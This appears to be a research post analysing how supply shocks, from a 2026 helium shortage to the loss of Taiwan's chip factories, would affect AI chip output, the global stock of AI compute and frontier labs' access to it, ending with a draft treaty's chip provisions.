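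Chipmakers could afford the higher helium prices. Helium accounts for less than 1% of the cost of making a wafer, according to TrendForce, so even the tripling of spot prices that CBS News reported in October would add less than 2%. GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker, expected the shortage to take about half a percentage point off its profit margin in each quarter of 2026, according to *The Iran War's Helium disconnect Update* (Hutcheson, 2026).

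Recycling reduced the problem further at TSMC, which recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses at its leading factories. If a factory needs 100 units a month, recovers 85 and bought 88% of the other 15 from Qatar, it has to replace about 13 units. Without recycling, it would have to replace 88.

Gas companies also had helium reserves, stored as gas in underground salt caverns. Linde opened one cavern in Beaumont, Texas, in 2025 with room for over 3 billion cubic feet (about 85 million cubic meters), more than Qatar produces in a year. Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* quotes a Moody's analyst who said that existing caverns hold more than the chip industry uses in a year. Public reports don't show how much companies have withdrawn since March, so it is hard to judge how long the present arrangement can last.

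### Did any factory cut production?

No chipmaker has reported cutting production for lack of helium. TSMC, Infineon and STMicroelectronics all said in the spring or early summer that they had seen or expected no significant effect. Ten weeks into the war, Hutcheson found no measurable change in the industry's sales or output. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided "broad" disruptions by the end of July, though this does not rule out smaller ones. In November the chemist Sophia Hayes told Marketplace that she had heard of no plant closures.

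Companies have a reason to reassure investors, so their sales are better evidence than their statements. TSMC's high-performance computing revenue rose 22% in the third quarter, several months into the war, which is hard to reconcile with a serious helium shortage at the company. A loss of 1% or 2% could easily go unnoticed amid such growth.

There are two hints of trouble short of a closure. One of Polar's three helium suppliers has rationed the gas. Polar makes chips for cars, data centers and the military, but no AI processors. PhoneArena reported in the spring that the equipment makers VAT and Mycronic had felt effects beyond higher prices, but it is a weak source for this, and neither company makes chips.

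The war also threatened the gas supply for Taiwan's power stations. Taiwan generated more than 40% of its electricity from imported gas before the war and stored only about 11 days' worth, so a shortage could have stopped chip factories even if they had plenty of helium. Qatar had supplied 18.7% of the world's liquefied natural gas, and its exports fell almost to zero at first. Yet the International Energy Agency expects world supply to fall by only 3% in 2026, according to Steptoe's *How The US-Iran War Is Shaping Qatar’s Future* (2026), which credits new American capacity and greater use of coal in Asia for easing prices. TSMC's sales suggest that Taiwan's chip factories kept their power.

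### Shocks with no second source

The replacement supply is also vulnerable. Qatar's energy minister said in Mint's *How has Qatar lost ‘billions and billions’ due to Strait of Hormuz* (2026) that two of the country's gas units will stay out of action until mid-to-late 2029. A former gas executive told CBS News that until this year Asian chipmakers had only two qualified sources of helium, Qatar and ExxonMobil. Most American helium comes from one facility in Wyoming, a state that produces about a fifth of the world's supply. If production in Wyoming stopped while Qatar was still cut off, a little under half of normal world supply would remain. That is about twice what chip factories need, but they would have to outbid hospitals and rocket makers for most of it and approve gas from unfamiliar suppliers.

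The United States sold its federal helium reserve in 2024. Kornbluth thinks the shortage would end almost at once if the strait reopened, according to Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026).

Helium, neon and quartz are also easier to replace than a production step. Helium from Texas works as well as helium from Qatar once a chipmaker has checked its purity, whereas moving a chip design to another company's factory takes years. Chipmakers can also store gas for later use, unlike spare time on a packaging line. Chipmakers use only a fifth to a quarter of the world's helium, so they could outbid other buyers for more. AI chip designers already buy nearly all advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so they have few other customers to outbid.

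None of these shocks stopped a whole production step for months, so they aren't evidence of how AI chip output would respond to one that did. Losing a third of the world's helium supply for nine months caused no measurable fall in chip output. If a third of the world's advanced packaging stopped for nine months while packaging was limiting AI chip production, AI chip output that year would be about 25% lower than planned.

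## Losing Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips and packages nearly all AI chips. Unlike any shock since 2020, losing its factories would stop several production steps at once, possibly for years. China could cut off, capture or destroy the factories, each with different consequences.

| | State of the factories | What would stop them | When they could restart |
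|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | Intact | Lack of gas, materials and memory | Probably weeks after it ended |
| Invasion | Possibly intact | Power cuts, missing staff, no foreign parts | After years, if at all |
| Destruction | Gone | Missiles, demolition or sabotage | Only as new factories, mostly elsewhere |

### Blockade, invasion and destruction

In a blockade, power would probably fail first, because Taiwan stored only about 11 days' worth of gas for its power stations before the war on Iran. The government could stretch that by cutting power to homes and other industries, but probably only for weeks. TSMC's helium would last longer.

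AI chips would be harder to keep making than most other chips, because TSMC can't finish them without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), much of which comes from South Korea. If China closed only Taiwan's ports, TSMC could keep flying memory in and finished chips out until electricity ran short, since the gas for Taiwan's power plants arrives by ship. If China also closed the airspace, deliveries would stop on the first day, and about five months' worth of unfinished wafers would be stuck on the island. Nvidia's customers could then get little beyond its own stock of finished products, which was about six weeks' worth in January.

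An invasion would also mean losing the people who run the factories. Yadav and Reason, in a Bristol AI Safety Centre report on keeping Taiwan's chip industry out of Chinese hands, say that ASML's machines might not run properly for even a day without someone managing them. ASML is unlikely to send engineers or parts to a factory under Chinese occupation, and Washington already keeps it from selling its most advanced machines to China. Captured factories would therefore be of little use to China for making leading-edge chips.

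Taiwan could also disable the factories itself. Yadav and Reason doubt that threatening to blow them up would deter Beijing, because China wants Taiwan mainly for political reasons. Demolition could damage Taiwanese morale and give the United States less reason to fight for the island. They find it more credible that Taiwan would sabotage the factories as a last resort, for example by damaging the photomasks that carry the circuit patterns. In 2022 Taiwan's intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, said that China might seize the golden hen but would get no golden eggs. Yadav and Reason think key engineers are unlikely to be evacuated, because someone would have to identify the irreplaceable ones in time, and those engineers would have to be willing to go back later.

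Most accounts of someone deliberately destroying the factories assume that Taiwan or the United States would do it. The analyst Claus Assholm asks whether China might do it instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC*. Ben Thompson's warning about missiles also suggests this possibility, since China could fire them without landing troops.

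### Which factories would remain

Handel Jones, who runs the consultancy International Business Strategies, estimates that TSMC's first Arizona factory processes about 30,000 wafers a month at 4 nanometers, while the company processes 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month in Taiwan. His estimates come from a New York Times report that UDN summarized in December. Jones puts Arizona at 10% to 12% of TSMC's supply, which matches Arizona's output divided by Taiwan's. Arizona's share of the two combined is 9% to 11%.

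About a fifth of the world's advanced logic capacity would survive the loss of Taiwan's factories. TSMC owns about 90% of the world total, and a tenth of that is in Arizona. The other 10% belongs mostly to Samsung and Intel. AI companies could use only part of the surviving capacity, because Samsung and Intel fill many of their lines with their own products and few of TSMC's customers could switch to them quickly.

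The Arizona factory has other customers. Apple is the largest and expects to get more than 100 million chips from it this year, UDN reported. If each chip is about 100 square millimeters, roughly the size of a phone processor, a wafer yields 500 to 600 good ones. Apple's order would then use 170,000 to 200,000 wafers, around half of what the factory processes in a year. AMD has shipped millions of server processors from the same site, according to TradingCenter's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona*. Nvidia makes some Blackwell chips there, but its newer Rubin chips only in Taiwan.

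TSMC is slowly adding capacity outside Taiwan. It expects its second Arizona factory to start volume production of 3-nanometer chips in the third quarter of 2027, and its second Japanese factory in 2028, according to UDN. It plans to move equipment into a third Arizona factory in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). But over the next few years, TSMC will build 13 factories in Taiwan and only five or six abroad, 张 reported from the October earnings call. Wei now thinks it will be hard to reach an earlier goal of putting 30% of the most advanced capacity in the United States, according to All About Industries.

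Taiwanese law adds another delay by requiring overseas factories to stay at least one generation behind those at home, partly so that the United States and its allies keep a reason to defend the island.

### Why American wafers fly to Taiwan

The dies on wafers made in Phoenix still have to be packaged with memory. TSMC does all of its packaging in Taiwan, so it flies the Arizona wafers there, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026). In June, Taiwan's Central News Agency summarized a New York Times report in *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026), which concluded that advanced packaging had made the United States more dependent on Taiwan than before, even as it gained chip factories of its own.

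American packaging plants will take several years to fill the gap:

- GlobalFoundries will make interposers for TSMC in New York from the first half of 2028, under a five-year, $2 billion agreement. The deal covers only the interposers, Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* notes. Another plant still has to bond the dies and memory to them, mount the result on a substrate and test it.
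- Amkor's Arizona plant, which will support CoWoS, is due to start in 2028. Apple is reportedly its first and largest customer, according to Tom's Hardware, so AI chips may not get most of the early capacity.
- TSMC plans to open its own advanced packaging plant in Arizona by 2029, TrendForce reported.

Intel is the nearest large alternative for packaging. Its EMIB-T technology connects dies through small silicon bridges set into the substrate instead of a full interposer. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in July that the process was meeting its yield targets and that Intel was preparing to expand it for 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. EMIB-T suits the custom chips that Google and Amazon design. A chip laid out for CoWoS would need some redesign and new testing before Intel could package it.

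### How much AI chip output would survive

If all production in Taiwan stopped on January 1, 2027, and every factory elsewhere kept to its plans, the remaining output of AI chips would be limited by whichever was scarcer, logic or packaging. Memory would be plentiful as long as South Korea stayed out of the war.

For comparison, the industry had planned an estimated 198,000 wafers a month of advanced packaging capacity for 2027. Taiwanese press reports put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. Steady growth between those dates would give TSMC an average of about 163,000 in 2027. If TSMC keeps a 90% share, its direct competitors add about 18,000. Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid expect Intel's lines to add the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000.

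Half of the competitors' 18,000 is probably outside Taiwan, though this is a guess. With Intel, about 26,500 would survive. Arizona's 30,000 logic wafers a month would yield about 1.08 million good Blackwell dies, at 36 per wafer. An interposer wafer carries 32 dies, so Arizona could fill nearly 34,000 interposer wafers a month if it made nothing else, or 17,000 if other customers kept half its capacity.

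| Assumption | Interposer wafers that logic allows | Interposer wafers that packaging allows | Share of planned output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona makes only AI chips, and Intel can package them | 34,000 | 26,500 | 13% |
| AI chips get half of Arizona's wafers, and Intel can package them | 17,000 | 26,500 | 9% |
| AI chips get half, and Intel's lines can't take them in time | 17,000 | 9,000 | 5% |

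So in the first year, roughly a tenth or less of the planned AI chips would still be made. The estimate leaves out China's own AI chips. It also assumes that packaging plants elsewhere could still get the substrates and other parts they now buy in Taiwan. In the first few months the share could be close to zero, because dies made in Arizona would pile up while customers approved new packaging lines.

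Analysts expect Intel's packaging to more than double in 2028, to the equivalent of 40,000 to 45,000 wafers a month. If Arizona's second factory were as large as its first and made mostly AI chips, the surviving share of that year's planned output would rise to nearly a fifth.

### How long recovery would take

Two published estimates of the recovery time, 20 months and about 15 years, are far apart mostly because they measure different things.

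| Estimate | What would take that long | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Rivals catching up with TSMC | Not stated where the figure is quoted |
| About 15 years | World processor output recovering from early-2000s levels | Taiwan's whole chip industry is lost, including suppliers and perhaps engineers |

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives both estimates. It cites a report for the 20 months but doesn't explain how the report reached that figure. The figure seems to describe how soon Samsung or Intel could make chips as good as TSMC's. To replace TSMC's volume, they would also need enough factories.

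The 15-year estimate comes from a newsletter discussion held soon after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. One speaker worked on technology policy for the American chip industry's trade association. The speakers argued that replacing Taiwan's industry would cost trillions of dollars, that the know-how lies with engineers who might be trapped or unwilling to work, and that factories elsewhere depend on Taiwanese materials.

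The prediction that chip output would fall to early-2000s levels looks too pessimistic. According to Assholm's figures, Taiwan has 22% of the world's chip capacity, so its loss alone would leave 78%. Output could fall that far only if a lack of Taiwanese materials also closed most factories elsewhere. The argument about know-how has also weakened since 2022, when TSMC's Arizona site had not yet made a chip for sale. TSMC now says that the share of working chips there matches Taiwan's, but it achieved this with the help of Taiwanese engineers and suppliers, which a war might make impossible.

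Tom's Hardware also warns that electronics could go back by about 15 to 20 years, which is how far technology would regress, not how long recovery would take. The figure comes from Assholm's scenario, in which South Korea loses its factories too, and with them most of the world's HBM production. The scenario is useful for thinking about a wider war, but it is a poor forecast of what would happen if only Taiwan's factories were lost.

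Replacing Taiwan's chipmaking machines would take less time than replacing its factories. Yadav and Reason cite a 2022 figure that TSMC owned half of all ASML machines. If that holds for the 250 to 300 EUV machines that chipmakers have now, Taiwan would lose up to 150. ASML could replace them in under two years at the output it plans for 2027 and 2028. But the replacements would have to go into new factories, which take three to five years to build and bring to full output. TSMC agreed to build in Arizona in May 2020 and, even in peacetime, didn't reach volume production there until the fourth quarter of 2024, four and a half years later.

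AI chip output therefore seems most likely to return to its 2026 level in about four to six years. Recovery would be faster if many engineers escaped Taiwan and governments waived the usual permit requirements, and slower if the fighting spread to South Korea or Japan.

### Do the factories deter an attack or invite one?

Many people believe the factories protect Taiwan, an idea often called the "silicon shield." On this view, China would hesitate to attack because it would lose chips its industries need, and the United States would have a reason to defend the island because it needs the chips too.

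Policy researchers Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, published by the national-security site Lawfare, that AI is turning Taiwan's chip factories from a deterrent against Chinese attack into a reason for one. American export controls have cut China off from the best Taiwanese chips, so it has less to lose if the factories stop. Meanwhile, America's lead in AI depends on those factories. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, taking Taiwan would both achieve unification and slow American AI.

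They also see a reason to hurry. The United States is unlikely to achieve meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, and the benefit of cutting off the chip supply will shrink as American factories open. TSMC's packaging plans are roughly consistent with that date.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick caution that politics will remain the main factor in Beijing's decision. China's economy is fragile, its army has little combat experience, and its leaders may think that talk of human-level AI is exaggerated. Chinese companies have also put much of their effort into applying AI in areas such as robotics. The argument concerns a belief that Xi Jinping might come to hold, and there is little public evidence that he holds it yet.

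In Assholm's version, the motive is instead that China would have the world's largest chip industry if Taiwan and South Korea were out of action. Tom's Hardware reports that China's share of capacity would jump from 12% to about a third. By the article's figures, though, half of the world's capacity would remain, and China's 12% would be only 24% of that, so China would also need to expand to reach a third. Its factories would still be far behind in advanced chips.

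The same worry leads Thompson to argue in Stratechery that China should depend on TSMC, because a country that needs the factories is less likely to bomb them. He would let Nvidia sell its chips to China and let Huawei order from TSMC directly, but would ban sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories to keep China dependent. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, opposes selling chips to China and has compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea."

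Thompson and Amodei disagree about which danger is greater. Thompson's policy would give China more computing power but also a stronger motive to leave TSMC alone. Amodei's would preserve the American lead, but if Thompson is right, a large enough lead would make the factories worth attacking. Peace has held for decades, but American military power was deterring China over the same period, so nobody can tell how much the chips contributed. If Yadav and Reason are right that chips come second to politics for Beijing, chips matter less, both as a deterrent and as a motive for attack, than supporters of either argument think.

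### How likely a war is

American officials now think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). For years they had focused on 2027, the date by which Xi reportedly told his military to be ready. Analysts always took that as a target for readiness, not an invasion date.

Anti-corruption purges have since left the seven-member commission that runs China's military with two active members, including Xi. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. If President Lai Ching-te's party wins again, one official said, "2028 becomes pretty sporty." The same official thought China had learned from Ukraine and Iran not to start a war it can't win quickly. *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) goes further and argues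 that talk of 2027 causes needless panic.

Taiwan's government is more worried. In June its defense ministry warned that it would get less notice of an attack than before, according to Centrum.cz's *Washington už nevěří na invazi na Tchaj-wan v roce 2027*.

Odds on forecasting markets have been gloomier than the American officials' assessments. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. An undated LessWrong post quotes these odds and gives Xi's age as 72, so they date from between June 2025 and June 2026, before the October report on American thinking. The post calls the 22% "maybe a bit high."

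The odds also imply that if no invasion has happened by the end of 2027, the chance of one in the next two years is (37 − 22) ÷ (100 − 22), or about 19%. If that is still roughly right and the chance for 2027 has fallen to, say, 3%, the chance of an invasion before 2030 is a little over 20%. This is a rough guess based on a play-money market, and it probably leaves out blockades, which the market's rules seem not to count. It is still several times higher than the odds Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave, which worked out at about 2% a year.

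Most AI forecasts give no odds of war, which is the LessWrong post's main criticism of them. Forecasters who mention Taiwan tend to assume that China would start a war because it feared losing the AI race. The post argues that Xi has other reasons to act. He might think his best chance is passing as China's economy slows and its population ages, and he is old enough to think about his legacy. Several forecasters now don't expect superhuman AI until the 2030s, so a war started for these other reasons could come first and delay it.

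The argument depends on AI taking that long. The post concedes that readers who expect a breakthrough before 2030 should give it less weight, and progress in 2026 has made early dates easier to believe. Either way, the post is right on the narrower point that forecasters who ignore a one-in-five risk of losing most chip production should say so. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did include that risk, whatever the flaws in their other numbers.

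The post also describes a crisis in which no factories are damaged. China might blockade Taiwan or seize some outlying islands and then bargain. The US might loosen its export controls, or give China access to TSMC's technology, in return for peace. AI chip output would then recover quickly, but more of the chips would go to China.

### The economy and AI funding

A war would also cause a deep recession, which would make it harder to pay for AI. The chip shortage of 2020–23 mostly affected older chips and still left millions of cars unbuilt. Taiwan earns more than 60% of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking, so losing it would delay far more kinds of products. Fighting would disrupt shipping through the region, and the United States and China might stop trading with each other. Lenders would become cautious, and the cloud companies would probably earn less.

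If the factories were gone, a lack of chips would at first still limit AI more than a lack of money. At the recent growth rate, AI capital spending would reach about $1.7 trillion in 2027. If only a tenth of the planned chips were available, they would cost about $170 billion at prewar prices, so funding would have to fall by 90% before it limited purchases more than supply did. But buyers would bid up the price of the remaining chips, and the companies with the most cash would get them.

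By contrast, a short blockade that ended without fighting could slow the growth of computing power more through the financial markets than through lost chip production. Four weeks without deliveries would remove about 8% of a year's chip supply, and factories could make up some of that later. If the scare led investors to cut AI spending by a quarter for a year, the loss would be about three times as large.

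Money would again become the bigger problem during rebuilding. TSMC's plan for Arizona costs $265 billion and covers ten chip factories, two packaging plants and a research center. Replacing Taiwan's factories would probably cost several times as much, and companies would have to raise the money during a recession, when private investors might well refuse. The US government has given TSMC $6.6 billion in grants for Arizona so far, and a wartime program would need far larger subsidies.

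## Computing power after deliveries fall or stop

Losing Taiwan's factories would cut the supply of new AI chips to roughly a tenth of what the industry had planned. The chips already running in data centers elsewhere would keep running. How much computing power remains after a shock follows from one sum:

next year's stock = this year's stock + deliveries − chips that fail or go out of service

### Flat, halved and zero deliveries

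Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, three times the total of a year earlier. So about 13.3 million of the 20 million arrived in 2025 alone. Leaving out failures for the moment, the stock would then have developed like this, in millions of H100e:

| Deliveries after 2025 | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing fast enough to multiply the stock 2.6-fold a year | 52 | 135 | 352 |
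| Flat at 13.3 million a year | 33.3 (1.67 times) | 46.7 (1.40 times) | 60 (1.29 times) |
| Halved to 6.7 million a year | 26.7 (1.33 times) | 33.3 (1.25 times) | 40 (1.20 times) |
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Flat deliveries would still have tripled the stock in three years, though the growth rate falls each year because the same 13.3 million is added to a larger total. Three years at the recent pace would have multiplied the stock more than 17-fold, so a lab planning on that pace would have ended up with about a sixth of the chips it expected.

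Flat deliveries can also mean more than 13.3 million H100e a year. The main designers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, or 18 million a year, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. If the factories had held that pace, the stock would have grown 1.9 times in 2026.

Deliveries have kept rising. Total sales grew 2.6-fold in a year, from about 12 million H100e in mid-2025 to about 31 million in mid-2026, and about 11 million of those arrived in the first half of 2026. Quarterly additions have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Google's supplier Broadcom doubled its TPU shipments in a single quarter, to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

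If the 2.5-fold trend holds through the second half of 2026, the total will be about 48 million at the end of the year, including 28 million delivered that year. These figures are extrapolated, but the multipliers barely depend on them. Flat deliveries in 2027 would raise the total to 1.58 times its end-of-2026 level, and halved deliveries would raise it to 1.29 times.

### Chips still on their way

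If TSMC started no new wafers, computing power would still rise for about five months as the wafers already in its factories became finished chips. Deliveries are probably running at a little over 3 million H100e a month at the end of 2026, so those five months would add about 16 million, or a third of the existing stock. If missiles destroyed the factories, the unfinished wafers would be lost too, and buyers would get only what designers held in inventory.

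Installation adds another delay. Chip sellers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the finished machines then take weeks or months to come online, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 12 to 16 million were running. If deliveries had ended then, running capacity would still have grown by 25% to 67% over the next three to six months as companies switched on chips they had already bought.

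A lab might therefore notice only rising prices for the first six months. This is one reason to distrust early reports that AI research is unaffected by a supply shock.

### How long the chips last

Once all the chips were installed, the stock would shrink as they wore out or their owners scrapped them. Chips generally last several years, though the exact figures are disputed, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Its totals don't subtract retired chips, because so few of the chips counted are old. The chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the stock at the end of 2025, based on the quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*.

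A young stock holds up well at first and then falls quickly. Suppose that deliveries stopped at the end of 2026 and that every chip died at exactly the same age. For three assumed lifetimes, the stock, in millions of H100e, would be:

| End of year | Chips last three years | Chips last four years | Chips last six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 46 | 48 | 48 |
| 2027 | 41 | 46 | 48 |
| 2028 | 28 | 41 | 48 |
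| 2029 | 0 | 28 | 46 |
| 2030 | 0 | 0 | 41 |

Real chips don't all fail at the same age, so the actual decline would be smoother. But the table shows why the risk of a halt depends so much on how long chips last. Rebuilding chip output after the loss of Taiwan would probably take four to six years. If chips lasted three years, researchers would have almost none left before the new factories opened, while if they lasted six, researchers would still have most of their chips in 2030.

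A chip's service life is unlikely to be as short as three years after a collapse, because service lives in normal times reflect economics as well as wear. Owners usually scrap a working chip when a newer one would earn more in the same space with the same electricity, and that reason disappears if no newer chips are coming. Prices in 2026 already suggest that owners have reason to keep older chips longer. Older chips normally get cheaper every quarter, but Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* reports that Amazon raised its price for reserving an H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, from $5.19 an hour in August to $5.97 in October.

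Physical failure is a separate question, and the best-known public measurement comes from a single training run. In 2024 Meta described a 54-day stretch of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s. Faults in a GPU or its memory interrupted the work 220 times. As an annual rate, that is:

220 × (365 ÷ 54) ÷ 16,384 ≈ 9% of chips a year

A fault that interrupts a training run does not always destroy the chip, and some faults clear after a restart, so 9% probably overstates permanent losses. But these chips were fairly new, and failures may become more common with age. I expect the true loss in the first few years to be well under 9%, but nobody has published figures for a large fleet that its owners were trying to keep running as long as possible.

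At a loss rate of 9% a year, which is a high estimate, a stock of 48 million H100e would lose about 4.3 million a year. Deliveries would have to fall by about 85% from the 2026 level before the stock stopped growing. Halving deliveries would fall far short of that, and no shock since 2020 has come close to it.

Losing Taiwan might stop the stock of AI computing power from growing. The surviving packaging lines could handle roughly 9,000 to 26,500 interposer wafers a month. At 16 chips per wafer, with 80% of them working and each Blackwell chip counting as about 2.5 H100e, that makes 3.5 million to 10 million H100e a year. The stock would lose up to 4.3 million H100e over the same year, so it would end the year between 2% smaller and 21% larger. The lower end seems more likely because the surviving lines would need months to get going. Losing Taiwan is therefore about the smallest plausible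 disaster that would stop growth, and even that would leave the stock roughly level for a year or two.

Counting in H100e also understates what labs would lose, because newer chips have improved in ways that calculating speed doesn't capture. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the stock's capacity to run AI agents, which repeatedly reread long contexts, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its calculating speed grew 2.6-fold. By this measure, one of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips does the work of eight H200s, as *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains. These figures come from a model of the hardware, and a real system that Epoch AI tested reached about half the predicted speed. A stop in deliveries would also end the growth from these other improvements.

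However, the same figures make ageing look less serious. Blackwell chips provided about 73% of the capacity for agents in mid-2026, and Google's newest TPUs another 14%. Everything else, including all the H100s, provided only 13%, so the oldest chips could all fail without greatly reducing that capacity.

### Taking a larger share

Frontier labs don't need the world's stock to grow in order to get more compute, as long as they can take chips from someone else. Estimates for December 2025 in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) show how much each of the five largest was using:

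| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the world's working stock of 16 million. Taking every other AI chip would have given them a one-time 2.6-fold increase in compute, equal to about eight months of growth at the fourfold yearly rate OpenAI had been achieving.

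The reserve looks more adequate for a few labs than for all five. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18% of the working stock. To quadruple their compute in a year, they would have needed 44% of it if deliveries stayed flat and 73% if deliveries stopped. A second year of quadrupling would take more than 100% in every case, so even the best-placed labs could keep up their old pace for one year at most. Even without a shock, the labs were on course to use up the reserve within a few years, and it has probably shrunk since 2025.

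Labs could instead draw on the reserve slowly. If the stock stayed level and the five labs raised their share from 38% to 60% over two years, their compute would grow by about 25% a year.

They would have to get the chips from their owners, which is harder than the percentages suggest. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent nearly everything. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, which keep the same chips in its fleet for several years. In a shock, those contracts would protect the chips OpenAI already had, but other customers' contracts would protect theirs too, so few chips might be available until the contracts ran out.

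Google is in the strongest position. It had about 4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, of which DeepMind used about 1.6 million, so Google could have given DeepMind about 2.5 times as much compute without buying more chips. Most of the rest runs Google's ad and search systems or goes to cloud customers, including Anthropic. Meta faces a similar choice between its lab and its feeds. Both companies would be reluctant to shift compute to their labs, since advertising pays for them. About 10% of AI compute has gone to China, where American labs are unlikely to be able to rent it.

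### Moving chips from users to research

A lab can also move compute from serving customers to research. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research, including training. Moving half of its serving chips to research would give it 1.5 times as much research compute. Moving all of them would double its research compute but shut down ChatGPT. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, so it had a smaller share to move.

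A lab also doesn't control some of the chips that serve its users. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their own clouds, and Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's. The cloud companies may run those chips themselves, so the lab can't simply reassign them to an experiment.

The cost would be severe, because labs depend on customer revenue to pay their bills. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching an annual rate of $45 billion in May 2026, while its spending on compute reportedly reached about $6 billion in the second quarter, or $24 billion a year. If Anthropic had halved its service at the same prices, its revenue would have dropped to about $22 billion a year, less than its compute bill alone. If scarcity had let it raise prices by half, its revenue would have been about $34 billion. A lab with rich investors could sustain a loss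 for a year or so, but few investors might be willing to cover one in the recession that a war would bring.

A lab could still do a lot with the chips it kept. xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest training runs with a public estimate, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. The 615,000 H100e that xAI had in late 2025 could repeat that run in about five days at full advertised speed, or two weeks at a third of it. A lab whose stock of chips stayed level could therefore train new models of today's size as often as its researchers had ideas worth trying. It could not train models ten or a hundred times larger, and the number of experiments it ran would stop growing. The limit on experiments may matter more, since most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

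### Who would lose out

Labs would probably cut service to free users first. OpenAI serves about a billion people, many of whom pay nothing. Labs have already limited heavy use at peak hours during the 2026 shortage, and in a collapse they would likely send most free requests to small models or drop them. In analyzing the 2026 shortage, Epoch AI expected access to the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. It did not think those users would necessarily get worse answers, because small models were improving quickly enough to match the frontier of a year or so before. Small models might not improve as quickly in a collapse that also slowed research.

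Start-ups, university laboratories and smaller AI developers would suffer next, because most of them rent chips by the hour or month and have neither long contracts nor chips of their own. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, while supply was still growing quickly. Without new supply, prices would rise much further, and companies such as Google would outbid universities.

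Owners of existing chips would benefit. If a company had bought $30 billion of GPUs and expected them to lose most of their value in five years, they would instead be worth more than it had paid. This rise in value is also why the labs couldn't count on the reserve. The cloud companies would be selling computing power that every lab needed, and the three largest, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, build AI models themselves.

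### Stopping AI on purpose

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would let chip production continue under tracking, and most of its provisions deal with the use of chips, including those that already exist. This suggests that ending chip production would not be enough to stop AI progress.

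A coalition led by the United States and China would first have to find the existing chips. The draft suggests using supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, monitoring of electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Owners would then have to move any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, into a facility open to inspectors. Training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval.

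The limit of 16 chips fits the ban on large runs closely. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, so 16 of them running without pause would take:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 32 million seconds, or one year

In practice it would take considerably longer. By the same arithmetic, the world's working stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 could do as many calculations in about half a minute. So if the factories closed but those chips stayed in use, there would be enough computing power for roughly a million forbidden runs a year.

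Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because better methods let a small training run produce a more capable model each year. They think limits on chips alone would become less effective over time, and they treat a freeze in chip supply as far short of a halt to AI progress.

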